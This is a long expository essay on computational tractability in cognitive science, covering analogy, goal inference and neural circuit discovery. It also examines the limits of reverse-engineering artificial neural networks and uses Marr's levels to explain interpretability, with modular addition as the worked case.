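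Timing a program can suggest such an explanation but cannot confirm it, since a better program might be fast on the same inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore tested the idea mathematically. They measured flatness as the number of elements divided by the height of the nesting, which gives about 3 for the solar system and the atom and 11 for the composer and the general. They proved that the problem stays hard even when this number is small. For example, suppose two flat descriptions of 100 elements are hard to match. Adding the same chain of 100 nested statements to both gives each one 200 elements and a height of about 100, which lowers its flatness to about 2 but leaves the difficult part in place.

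The solar system and the atom also have fewer objects, two each, than the composer's world and the general's, which have six each. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that finding the best analogy is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of objects in whichever description has more. A procedure can try every way of pairing the objects and, from each, build the rest of the mapping in polynomial time. With two objects on each side there are seven ways, counting those that leave some objects unpaired. With six there are 13,327, and with ten about 235 million. So if the theory is right, someone could quickly compare two long and intricate stories, as long as each has only a few characters.

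Wareham, Evans and van Rooij (2011), in *What Does (and Doesn’t) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?*, added more tractable sets. For example, a small total number of relations is enough by itself to make the problem tractable. The inheritance rules helped catch mistakes here. The 2008 paper had included the number of relations in a set for which the problem stays hard, which conflicts with the new result. Wareham and colleagues explain that this was a typo. Their own summary contains a similar slip. It lists the problem as tractable when the number of different relation names and the number of times each name occurs are both small, but as hard when these two parameters and two others are small. The tractability claim is correct, because a description with few names that each occur a few times has few relations.

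### How experts recall similar problems

Wareham and colleagues also studied how people find a useful analogy in memory. In a classic puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a tumor with radiation, but a beam strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumor from different directions. Remembering a story about a general who takes a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers over several weak bridges helps people solve the puzzle. Most people fail to recall such a story because they tend to remember problems that look similar on the surface, but experts do better.

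Gentner and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people recall relevant problems more easily when they store them as small, abstract summaries. Wareham and colleagues define retrieval as finding the solved problems in memory that have the best analogies with a new problem, and prove that small summaries do not make this tractable. Retrieval stays hard even if memory contains only two solved problems, or if the new problem is small and the stored ones are not. But it becomes tractable if no relation name occurs often in any description and either the stored problems or the new one is small.

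Wareham and colleagues call the original explanation incomplete rather than wrong, which seems fair. Their analysis replaced a vague idea about small summaries with a more specific claim that psychologists can check, and nobody had thought of repeated relation names as the missing condition. The inheritance rules also saved them a lot of work. They considered ten parameters, which form 1,023 possible sets, and the results they proved for eight of those sets settle 983 of them.

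### An experiment with squares

A thesis from Radboud University, *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* (2015), tested the prediction about the number of objects. Participants saw squares on both halves of a screen and had to identify which ones corresponded to each other. When there were more squares, they took longer and their mappings were further from the best one. The thesis concludes that these results are consistent with the model's predictions and support FPT-Cognition.

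This is weak support, because almost any theory predicts that people will be slower and less accurate with more things to compare. A better test would keep the number of objects fixed and add relations. According to the analysis, a suitable procedure handles extra relations efficiently, so people who use it should slow down much less than they do with extra objects. The amount they slow down as objects are added could also help identify their procedure. The number of ways to pair the objects rises from 7 to 34, 209 and 1,546 as the number on each side goes from two to five, so a person who tried every pairing would take about five to seven times as long each time an object was added to both sides. A smaller increase would suggest a better procedure or a heuristic.

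The drop in quality matters too, because it suggests that the theory describes what people compute only when there are few squares.

### Inferring other people's goals

The same method applies to a different ability, understanding other people's actions. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, finds a sour apple, puts it aside and keeps looking until he finds a candy bar. She concludes that he is hungry and also wants something sweet.

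Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people make such inferences by reasoning backward from actions to plans. The observer assumes that people tend to choose actions that achieve their goals, and uses probability to work out which goals best explain the actions. In their experiments, participants watched a figure move through a maze and judged which of three places it was heading for. Blokpoel found that the models used for the maze are tractable, but they assume that a person pursues only one goal at a time, and the boy in the kitchen has two.

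Blokpoel proved, by a reduction from Satisfiability, that allowing several goals at once makes the problem NP-hard. Each variable in the formula becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks. Each clause becomes an action that the person performs only if their goals make the clause true. Any set of goals that could explain all the actions therefore satisfies the formula.

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, then looked for parameters that make the problem tractable. According to the summary in Zeppi and Blokpoel's *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (2017), the problem is tractable if the observer has to infer few goals and each goal has few possible values. For instance, if the boy's hunger can be big, medium or little, and he either wants something sweet or does not, there are six combinations.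 Five goals with three values each have 243 combinations, but 30 such goals have about 200 trillion, and five goals with 1,000 values each have 10¹⁵. Neither few goals nor few values per goal is enough alone, even if the observer sees few actions and the person has few to choose from. Blokpoel had concluded in an earlier thesis that few goals would be enough.

The problem is also tractable if each goal has few values and one explanation is much more probable than all the others together. This fits the observation that people's intentions are often obvious.

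Zeppi and Blokpoel use these results to examine the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's idea that people can read one another's minds because culture has made them predictable. Children imitate adults, teachers pass on the same habits, and communities punish those who break norms. Such customs could plausibly reduce the number of goals people pursue at once, or make their actions less ambiguous. But both known tractable sets also require few possible values for each goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no cultural process that would ensure this. People share most of their intentions, but the shared list could still be very long.

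Later research, such as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), addresses situations in which the set of possible goals is large or even infinite. Researchers know which conditions would be enough to make goal inference tractable, but not whether people meet them.

### Where the predictions succeed and fail

*Tractability and the computational mind*, a review by Jakub Szymanik and Rineke Verbrugge, collects evidence from several other areas, some of it encouraging. The sentence "most of the dots are connected to each other" can mean that more than half of the dots form a group in which every pair is connected. Checking this on a large picture is again the problem of finding mutual friends. With "all" instead of "most", checking each pair once is enough. The review reports that the boundary between tractable and intractable sentences of this general kind predicts how difficult people find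 them.

The length of a concept's description helps predict how hard the concept is to learn, but this does not show that people fail where a problem becomes intractable. In 1961 Roger Shepard and colleagues taught people six kinds of category, each defined by three yes-or-no features, and found that some kinds were consistently harder to learn. Jacob Feldman showed in 2000 that the difficulty follows the length of the shortest logical formula for the category, although finding that formula is itself intractable. The formula for the easiest kind mentions one feature once, and the formula for the hardest mentions features ten times. Across 76 further concepts, formula length accounted for half of the variation in difficulty.

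Sometimes a new representation makes a theory tractable without restricting its inputs. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads and has to work out whether their own forehead is muddy. The usual logical model lists every combination of muddy and clean children, so it needs 2ⁿ possibilities for n children. Nina Gierasimczuk and Szymanik found a representation from the children's point of view that needs only 2n + 1, which for ten children means 21 possibilities instead of 1,024.

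The clearest mismatch between computational complexity and what people find difficult concerns beliefs about beliefs. Children usually understand at around four that someone can hold a false belief, but they can't answer questions such as whether Ayla knows that Murat knows that she moved the chocolate until they are between five and seven. Iris van de Pol and colleagues analyzed such stories in 2015 and proved that keeping track of the characters' beliefs is intractable in general. It becomes tractable if the story has few changes and each change involves few possible events, which seems to be true of the stories in experiments. The number of beliefs nested inside one another has little effect on the complexity, but it makes a large difference to children.

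People can find games difficult even when the best move is computationally easy to find. In simple games where two players take turns, a player can work out the best move in polynomial time by reasoning backward from the end. Yet children learn to reason about what an opponent thinks they will do in these games a few years later than they learn to answer the equivalent questions about stories, and even adults are not very good at it without training.

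Szymanik and Verbrugge suggest that children have difficulty with nested beliefs because they have to hold one answer in working memory while working out the next. This is plausible, since two small tasks can both fall well within a tractable class and still make very different demands on memory.

### Too many possible explanations

Finding parameters that make a theory tractable is easier than it sounds. In the analysis of memory for solved problems, the inheritance rules imply that at least 880 of the 1,023 possible sets are enough. Most of these contain parameters that do no work, but even without them five sets remain:

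- few objects
- few relations
- few relation names, each of which occurs rarely
- small stored problems in which no relation name occurs often
- a small new problem in which no relation name occurs often

For the last two, the limit on repeated names has to hold in both the stored problems and the new one.

These are five explanations of why experts are fast, and the proofs give no reason to prefer any one of them. Wareham and colleagues call such an explanation valid if its parameters provably make the problem tractable, and veridical if people rely on those parameters. Only experiments can show that an explanation is veridical. A theorist who can keep adding parameters will probably find a valid explanation eventually, whether or not the theory is true.

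The choice of parameters therefore needs its own evidence. Wareham and colleagues conjecture that relation names rarely repeat in people's descriptions of problems, and suggest checking this with experiments and by counting repetitions in the descriptions that researchers have used in computer simulations. Counting would be easy, but because researchers wrote those descriptions, a low count would reflect how psychologists describe problems to a program, which may not be how an expert's memory stores them.

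## From the mind's problem to the scientist's problem

Gentner's theory describes what people do when they notice that an atom resembles the solar system. A psychologist who wants to test or replace the theory has a different task, working out what people are doing from their behavior or brains. This task also starts from given information and should end in a definite result, so complexity theorists can analyze it with the same tools. From 2018 onward, a few researchers did so, first for brains and then for artificial networks. The cognitive scientist Adolfi, who worked on both, describes the aim as characterizing the "scope and limits" of the procedures scientists use to discover explanations.

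### Finding the neurons behind a behavior

Neuroscientists can record from large numbers of neurons in a living animal, switch chosen neurons on or off with light, and map how the neurons of a small brain connect. Many expect better versions of these tools to reveal how brains produce behavior. In *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits*, Ramaswamy (2018) began to examine this expectation with complexity theory. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) then assumed that neuroscientists had nearly perfect tools and asked how many experiments they would still need.

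The imagined experimenter studies one animal with one trained behavior, such as signaling that it recognizes an odor. The experimenter has a complete wiring diagram, can record every neuron, and can stimulate or silence any set of them. Each experiment also gives a yes-or-no reading of whether the animal behaved correctly, which the experimenter can use to plan the next one.

Ramaswamy calls a set of neurons a degenerate circuit if the animal can still perform the behavior with every other neuron silenced. Biologists call a system degenerate when different parts of it can do the same job. The whole brain always qualifies, so the interesting circuits are the small ones. Three of Ramaswamy's six questions are about finding a degenerate circuit of a given size, one of a given size that contains no smaller degenerate circuit, and the smallest one. The other three concern neurons that the animal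 cannot do without, such as those that belong to every degenerate circuit. Ramaswamy argues that anyone with a comprehensive understanding of how the brain produces the behavior should be able to answer all six quickly.

All six are intractable if P ≠ NP. For the first three, the proof translates the problem of finding k mutual friends into a nervous system. Each person becomes a neuron, and the neurons of friends connect to each other. A sensory neuron excites all of them, and they all send signals to a motor neuron that produces the behavior. When the odor arrives, each person's neuron fires once, then fires again only if at least k − 1 of its neighbors have just fired. The motor neuron responds if everyone's neuron fires together, so the intact animal behaves correctly. It also responds if just k neurons fire twice in succession. If the experimenter silences all but k of the people's neurons,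 the behavior survives only if each of the k is connected to all the others. The nervous system has a degenerate circuit of k + 2 neurons exactly when the group of people contains k mutual friends.

Ramaswamy shows that more realistic wiring does not remove the difficulty. The proofs still work for circuits with inhibitory neurons and many one-way connections. One of the six questions also stays hard for a circuit made entirely of separate modules, although some neuroscientists had hoped that brains would be easier to analyze because they consist of modules.

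The paper concludes that the experimenter may need exponentially many experiments, which is more than NP-hardness implies. NP-hardness concerns the total work, which includes the planning between experiments as well as the experiments themselves. In the nervous system built from a friendship network, the wiring diagram already shows who is friends with whom. An experimenter who knew how these neurons worked could therefore find the circuit by a very long calculation, without doing any experiments.

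In practice, an experimenter who studies a living animal runs out of time much sooner, because the number of neurons in most animals exceeds the number of seconds in their lives. A person who lives for 80 years lives for about 2.5 billion seconds and has, by Ramaswamy's figure, a hundred billion neurons, so at one experiment per second, nobody could silence each neuron even once. A computer simulation would remove this limit but not the intractability, since the proofs also apply to an exact simulation that the experimenter can manipulate at will. Experimenters can manipulate an artificial neural network in the same way, and Ramaswamy suggested that they might face a similar barrier there.

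In a 2020 decision letter on *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, reviewers for the journal eLife accepted the proof and called the issue extremely important, but doubted that the result applied to real brains. The proof shows that some circuits are hard to analyze, but those in brains may not be among them. The reviewers pointed out that a standard version of Satisfiability is NP-complete but hard to solve only in a narrow range of cases. They asked for an analysis of more realistic circuits and suggested deep networks, for which they suspected the questions were unanswerable.

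The reviewers also questioned the definition of understanding, since neuroscientists more often use the word to mean a short description of what a circuit computes and by what algorithm. In that sense, someone can understand a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, perhaps without being able to answer any of the six questions. This objection seems right, and it limits the result to the demanding kind of understanding that Ramaswamy calls comprehensive.

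A follow-up, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), considers recurrent circuits like those in the brain, where a neuron's state can depend on its own earlier state. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP and probably much more. Multi-layer perceptrons have no loops, so the stronger hardness result does not automatically carry over to them.

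### Inferring a theory from behavior

Many cognitive scientists study behavior without recording from neurons. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) analyze the cognitive scientist's task through an imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, whose observations contain no errors. The paper even supposes that Conjectura knows all the facts, present and future, and that only one acceptable theory fits them.

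Conjectura is given a list of observations, each pairing a situation with a behavior, and makes some assumptions about the kind of function that produced them. The task is to describe such a function in some scientific language, using at most K symbols, so that it permits every observed behavior in the situation where it occurred. If no such description exists, Conjectura must say so. A second version of the problem asks for an algorithm instead of a function.

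Rich and colleagues prove the same set of results, which they call the Conjectura theorems, for both versions:

- If explanations can be of any length, then for some languages no procedure can always solve the problem, however long it runs.
- If there is a maximum length, some procedure always solves it.
- Even with a maximum length, the problem is intractable for some languages, including some that can describe only tractable functions.
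- With a maximum length and a language of this kind, Conjectura can quickly check whether a proposed explanation fits.

Without a maximum length, Conjectura could check all possible descriptions from the shortest upward and find one that fits, if one exists. But if none fits, the search would never end, and Conjectura would never learn that the answer is "none". A maximum length makes the number of descriptions finite, but the list can still be extremely long. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, the number of possible texts of 1,000 characters has 1,478 digits.

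The problem is hard "for some languages", but not all. In the paper's example, the observations are people's choices from sets of options. Conjectura assumes that each person assigns a value to every option and may choose any option whose value reaches a threshold. This version is easy to solve because Conjectura can give every option the same value and set the threshold no higher than that value. The theory then permits every choice and so fits any data, though it explains nothing. Rich and colleagues say that their results hold under other definitions of fitting the data. The problem also stays hard if the explanation has to fit only half of the observations, or if the system has few internal states and follows simple rules. But a scientist still has to check whether the theorems apply to a particular kind of theory.

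Rich and colleagues conclude that cognitive scientists should welcome a variety of approaches rather than look for a fixed procedure that generates explanations. They argue that any fixed set of fast procedures must fail on some data. The reasoning is the same as for Gigerenzer's toolbox of heuristics, since Conjectura can quickly check whether a result fits. This is a good reason not to rely on one method, but it does not show that a more varied community would find the explanation in a reasonable time, because every real community also has a finite number of methods.

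The theorems concern how hard a mechanism is to find, and they hold even when a tractable mechanism produced the data, so they are not evidence that the mechanism doesn't exist. But *Intractability in Cognitive Science*, a 2025 essay from Against Professional Philosophy, draws a stronger conclusion and treats them as a significant challenge to mechanistic theories of mind.

### From brains to artificial networks

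In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) analyze the implementationist attempt to explain cognition by starting from the brain's physical parts, whereas functionalists start from what the mind does. They imagine a researcher who has a neural network, a stimulus, a behavior and a way of running systematic experiments. The researcher's task, which they call circuit cracking, is to find a circuit that is sufficient to produce the behavior in response to the stimulus. They prove that this task is intractable, even to approximate, without the obstacles that researchers usually blame, namely incomplete wiring diagrams and limits on what one can observe or change.

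Conjectura's problem is the functionalist's problem and is also intractable, so this result gives functionalists no advantage, though they might welcome it. A listener, Leslie Blaha, asked how the approach differed from stating one's assumptions very carefully. Adolfi and van Rooij do have to state their assumptions precisely, but the proof adds something that one could not learn by reading them.

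*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already noted that researchers could run almost any experiment on artificial networks and still did not understand them in a meaningful way. Many nevertheless expected easy access to make a large difference. In 2023, Lindsay and Bau wrote that experiments on artificial networks are easier, faster and more thorough than those on brains because the networks are "fully observable and perturbable". Some cognitive scientists hoped to train a network on a task, then analyze its parts to extract a theory of how the task can be done.

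Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, call these expectations folklore and test them on multi-layer perceptrons with a yes-or-no output. The researcher knows every weight and can remove any neuron. In the local version of the problem, the researcher is given a network, one input and a number u, and must decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network on that input. In the global version, the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

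Both versions are NP-hard, again because a fast procedure for either could be used to find groups of mutual friends quickly. The proof constructs a neural network with an input neuron, a layer with one neuron per person, a layer with one neuron per friendship, and an output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons of both friends are active. When the search is for five mutual friends, the output neuron is active only if at least ten friendship neurons are, since five people form ten pairs. A circuit that keeps the output neuron active must therefore include ten friendship neurons, the neurons of everyone in those friendships, and the input and output neurons. Ten friendships involve at least five people, and exactly five only if all of them are friends with one another. So a circuit of 17 neurons is enough exactly when there are five mutual friends.

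This network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Because finding k mutual friends is W[1]-hard, the problem is also not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of the circuit, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. This remains true even if the weights are small and the network has few input and output neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number d, no fast procedure can always find a circuit with at most d more neurons than the smallest possible one. If such a procedure existed, a researcher could join d + 1 copies of a hard network and run the procedure on the result. The circuit it found would contain at most d unnecessary neurons, so at least one of the d + 1 copies would contain none, and the part of the circuit in that copy would be an exact solution to the original problem.

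They also prove that no family of fast procedures can come as close as one likes, in percentage terms, to the best answer. A fast procedure might still exist that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary, just as the guard at the bar could turn away at most twice as many guests as necessary. The paper's summary, which calls the problems infeasible to answer "even approximately", is therefore somewhat too strong.

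Adolfi and colleagues conclude that full access to a network does not by itself make questions about it efficient to answer. If the results hold more generally, theories hidden in a trained network could be as hard to discover as theories in the outside world. The researchers suggest looking for fast methods that rely on extra knowledge of the problem or apply only to restricted kinds of network. They also warn engineers not to rely on making a system safe by analyzing its inner workings after training.

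Lindsay and Bau's comparison with brains still holds. Experiments are easier on artificial networks, and an NP-hardness proof for one problem does not show that it is as hard in practice as another. But the proof undermines the inference that easy experiments lead to easy explanations, because faster experiments add little to the size of network that an exponential search can handle.

### Research without a guarantee of success

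A hardness proof counts against a theory of the mind only because people succeed at the task. But suppose a neuroscientist wants to find the smallest circuit behind an animal's recognition of an odor, and this problem is proved intractable. The proof conflicts with no observation, because nobody has reliably found such circuits in all kinds of nervous systems. The animal's success shows only that recognizing the odor is feasible, and scientists may still be unable to explain it.

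A psychologist who learns that a theory of vision is intractable should therefore look for a mistake in the theory, but a neuroscientist who learns the same about a research question may have made no mistake, and there may be no efficient way to answer the question in general. If researchers did start to answer it reliably for a wide range of networks, their success would suggest, by the earlier inference, that those networks lack whatever makes the constructed ones hard. Theorists could then try to find out what that is.

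Failure is harder to interpret. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) discusses the search for correspondences between measures of behavior and measures of the brain. For example, the curve describing how bright a patch of light looks at different contrasts might match the curve describing how neurons respond to it. After nearly two centuries of research, few such correspondences are robust. Ozkirli and colleagues argue that complexity may be one reason, in which case reducing behavior to brain activity may be impossible. They also list methodological and conceptual problems that could explain the same failures. Even if the correspondences are intractable to find, they may still exist.

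Analyzing the scientist's problem instead of the mind's also makes one premise of the original argument unnecessary. The Tractable Cognition thesis assumes that cognitive capacities are computations, which some critics deny. But scientists who think the brain computes nothing still have to plan experiments and draw conclusions from them. In an abstract for *Symposium bases of cognition* (2026), a meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Adolfi therefore says that complexity theory is relevant whether or not one accepts that cognition is computation.

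Rich and colleagues assume that scientists, like other people, can solve only tractable problems. But the limit on scientists is looser in practice, because they have computers and can work on a problem for years. A search of 2⁴⁰ steps would take about three and a half years at 10,000 steps a second, the speed van Rooij uses as an example, but about 18 minutes on a computer at a billion steps a second. A parameter may therefore be small enough for scientists' computations even if it is too large to explain how someone understands a sentence.

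Scientists also don't need to succeed as widely as minds do. A theory of vision has to cover everything people can see, whereas a scientist may want to explain only one brain or one network. The hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network the definition allows, but they don't rule out explaining a particular network. As Rich and colleagues acknowledge, Conjectura could find a good explanation by luck and recognize it.

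One experiment is enough to check that a set of neurons is a degenerate circuit, but Ramaswamy did not know of a fast way to check that it is the smallest one. A neuroscientist who found the smallest circuit by luck might therefore never know it.

### Choosing an easier question

When a theory of the mind is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the function that the mind is supposed to compute, but the new function still has to match what people do. Scientists have more freedom to revise their own questions. An animal's brain doesn't determine whether a neuroscientist should look for the smallest circuit or settle for a fairly small one. The main drawback of an easier question is that its answer may be less useful.

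Ramaswamy gives an example in which the gain is enormous. If an experimenter silenced the neurons of a brain one by one, in any order, until none was left, a behavior that worked at the start would fail by the end, so at some point silencing one more neuron must break it. To find such a point, the experimenter first silences half of the neurons in the order. If the behavior survives, the experimenter next silences the first three quarters, and if it fails, only the first quarter. Each experiment halves the range left to search, so about 37 experiments are enough for a hundred billion neurons.

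The neurons still active just before the behavior breaks form a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit reproduces the behavior, and the experimenter knows at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. But it may contain billions of other neurons that contribute nothing, and silencing neurons in a different order may lead to a different circuit. It may be a useful place to start investigating a mechanism, but it won't help someone who wants to know everything that is involved.

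Scientists can also restrict the difficult question to certain kinds of circuit. For example, if they know that a behavior depends on a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, they can infer that silencing a whole group will stop the behavior. Ramaswamy expects this approach to be more fruitful but harder, because scientists need a theory of the circuit before they begin experiments.

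Recent work on models of real nervous systems reflects a similar choice. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches models based on wiring diagrams for circuits sufficient to reproduce a behavior within a stated tolerance. It notes that there are generally many such circuits, so finding one does not rule out others. It also warns that the animal may not need a circuit that is sufficient in the model.

A question can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, object to the common idea that cognitive science is reverse engineering, because the term covers two incompatible activities. One is copying a substance, as Europeans did when they looked for ingredients and a method to reproduce the properties of Chinese porcelain. They first produced true porcelain in 1708, roughly four centuries after its invention. The other is copying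 a computer, as engineers in the Soviet bloc did with IBM's System/360.

Guest and colleagues formalize the first activity as a search. The input is a set of possible ingredients, a class of methods and a list of the target's properties, and the task is to find ingredients and a method that reproduce all the relevant properties.

Their main complaint is that cognitive scientists mix the two activities. Researchers who say the mind is a computer often compare brains with artificial networks by measuring how similar their structure or activity is, as one would compare two samples of porcelain. But computers made of very different parts can carry out the same computation, so such similarity is poor evidence that a network and a brain compute the same thing. If Guest and colleagues are right, a researcher could find a network's circuits quickly and still learn little about the mind from them.

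They also argue that neither kind of reverse engineering suits things nobody engineered, such as brains. Artificial networks are a less clear case, because engineers design the architecture and training procedure but usually not the circuits that training produces.

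## Marr's levels as a guide to explaining neural networks

When researchers find the circuit behind one of a network's behaviors, they have a list of neurons and connections but not an explanation of how these produce the behavior. In a position paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vilas and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often stop at this point. They recommend explaining networks at all of Marr's levels, from the function a network computes down to the parts that compute it. They draw on cognitive neuroscience, where researchers have run into similar problems in trying to explain behavior by the workings of the brain.

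### Problems that neuroscientists had met before

Researchers mistake the location of a part for an explanation. To test whether a part matters, they switch it off, or replace its activations with those from a different input, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the part affects the behavior, but they still don't know what operation it performs. Knowing only the location can mislead engineers. Hase and colleagues showed that intervening in the layers that carry a fact in a GPT language model does not reliably change the fact. Similarly, neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits process speech, but they understood each structure's role much better once they had a theory of the steps involved.

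Researchers also often choose their units of description by habit. Many looked for meaning in single neurons because earlier studies had done so. Later, many switched to directions in activation space, which are patterns spread across many neurons in fixed proportions. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to justify such choices. Neuroscientists who study speech had a reason when they switched from tracing the connections between neurons to studying the rhythms of whole groups. According to theories of speech recognition, listeners must cut sound into segments, and rhythms were a plausible way for a brain to do that.

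The remaining problem is with bottom-up research, in which researchers take a network apart, study each small piece without a prior theory, and hope to build up to an explanation of the whole. Vilas and colleagues object that these researchers still make assumptions when they choose which pieces, inputs and behaviors to study. They also usually start with small networks and simple tasks, with no guarantee that their methods will work on large ones. Neuroscientists similarly hoped to explain the brain by mapping its wiring in fine detail, and critics say that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that a neural circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function.

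The complaint about location is the strongest, since knowing where something happens does not imply knowing how. The complaint about scale is less certain because it is a prediction based on an analogy with brain mapping. Brain mapping may have disappointed partly because neuroscientists cannot read or change most of what they map, and researchers studying artificial networks do not face that obstacle.

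The word "level" has three meanings here. A level of explanation is a kind of question, such as what a card sorter does or how it does it. A level of abstraction is an amount of detail. One can describe the sorter's motor by its wiring or as a part that moves a card. A level of physical organization is a scale, such as a single gear or the whole machine. Vilas and colleagues treat the three as independent. A researcher who switches from describing neurons to describing directions has changed the level of abstraction, but is still describing the network's parts and has not yet said what the network computes.

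### Primitive operations

Marr's familiar scheme has three levels, but in 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio listed four. The additional level, between the algorithm and the hardware, described the particular mechanisms used to carry out the algorithm. Later authors dropped it. Vilas and colleagues bring it back as the level of primitive operations and representations, the basic building blocks of the system's algorithms.

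Factual recall illustrates the four levels, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the input is a subject and a relation (France, capital), and the output is the item that completes the triple to make a fact from some fixed set, such as facts about political geography.

A candidate algorithm gives every word in the vocabulary a score. "France" might raise the scores of Paris, wine and cheese, and "capital" might raise those of Paris, Rome and Tokyo. The two words together raise some scores further. The algorithm adds up the increases for each word and returns the word with the highest total, which is Paris.

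Each step that raises scores needs a mechanism that responds to a certain input by producing associated information. The proposed primitive is a key-value memory, a set of paired vectors in which the key detects a pattern, such as a mention of France, and the value adds the associated information. At the implementation level, a multi-layer perceptron inside a transformer can implement this memory, with the keys in one weight matrix and the values in the next.

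Primitives in this sense may emerge only during training, unlike the parts that engineers build into an architecture, such as neurons. Vilas and colleagues require theoretical grounds for a primitive, plenty of evidence, and a demonstration that the network's parts can implement it. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a strong demonstration of this kind. They calculate the weights of a fact-storing perceptron directly, without training, and the perceptron works inside a transformer. This shows that such layers can serve as memories, though a trained model might store facts differently.

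The boundary between primitives and algorithms is vague. Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that the two levels are described in similar terms, and that a step counts as a primitive only if there is evidence that it is a building block of the system. The level of primitives is therefore most useful for comparing networks, because researchers can see which operations recur.

### Testing an explanation

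Vilas and colleagues want researchers to write down the function they think a network computes, and then check that the network could compute it. Some functions are intractable, and a given architecture cannot express others. A transformer of fixed size does a polynomial amount of work in one pass over its input, so if P ≠ NP, it cannot in a single pass compute an NP-hard function correctly on inputs of every length. By the same reasoning as the Tractable Cognition argument, an explanation that attributes such a function to the transformer must be wrong somewhere.

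They also ask for severe tests, which a false explanation would probably fail. Repeating a test on an untrained network, where the proposed mechanism should be absent, is an easy way to make it more severe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters, using a 2009 brain-scanning study as an example. Neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found "activity" in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

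Vilas and colleagues also recommend comparing rival mechanisms, testing each method on a system whose design is already known, and checking whether an explanation still holds when engineers retrain or enlarge the model. They do not expect anyone to do all this at once, and they regard incomplete explanations as useful if researchers state what is missing.

### Modular addition, level by level

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network concerns addition on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this kind of addition. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network had one layer and the clock had 113 hours.

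At the computational level, the input is one of 12,769 possible pairs of numbers a and b from 0 to 112, and the output is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The network computes this function because its training rewarded correct answers, but training on only some of the pairs also rewards memorizing them. The network first memorized the training pairs and only later gave correct answers to new ones. A researcher who tested it early on the training pairs alone would have wrongly concluded that it could already add. Vilas and colleagues warn of this gap between behavior and capacity.

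The algorithm that the network eventually learned treats numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, nine is a turn of 270 degrees and five is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. The network represents each turn by its sine and cosine, and combines two turns with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb.

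Here ω sets how far around the circle each unit goes. For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos ω(a + b − c), which equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

One circle is not enough, because the answers next to the correct one score almost as high. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 if each unit is 1/113 of a turn, but about −0.61 if each unit is 40/113 of a turn. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how the network uses a set of these rotation sizes, called "key frequencies". Adding the scores from several circles makes the correct answer stand out.

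Nanda and colleagues did not use the level of primitives, but natural candidates are a point on a circle as the representation and combining two rotations as the operation. At the implementation level, the network's first matrix turns each number into sines and cosines, the attention and perceptron layers combine them, and the last matrices compute the scores. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies to see what happened.

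Each level adds something that the others leave out. Knowing the function does not identify the algorithm, since a lookup table of 12,769 answers would compute the same function. The algorithm could be carried out on paper, so describing it does not explain how the network implements it. A list of the important neurons would not have revealed that they were doing trigonometry.

Knowing what function a network computes can guide the search inside it. When researchers looked for frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication, they found a dense mixture of all of them, and the networks seemed to multiply with a much less readable algorithm than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the researchers' mistaken use of frequencies that suit addition.

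Multiplication on a clock with a prime number of hours becomes addition if one writes each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. With seven hours and base 3, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ leaves 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12. When the analysis used frequencies of these exponents, only a few frequencies mattered and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network turned multiplication into addition, which also supports treating rotation as a primitive, since rotation now appears in networks trained on two different tasks.

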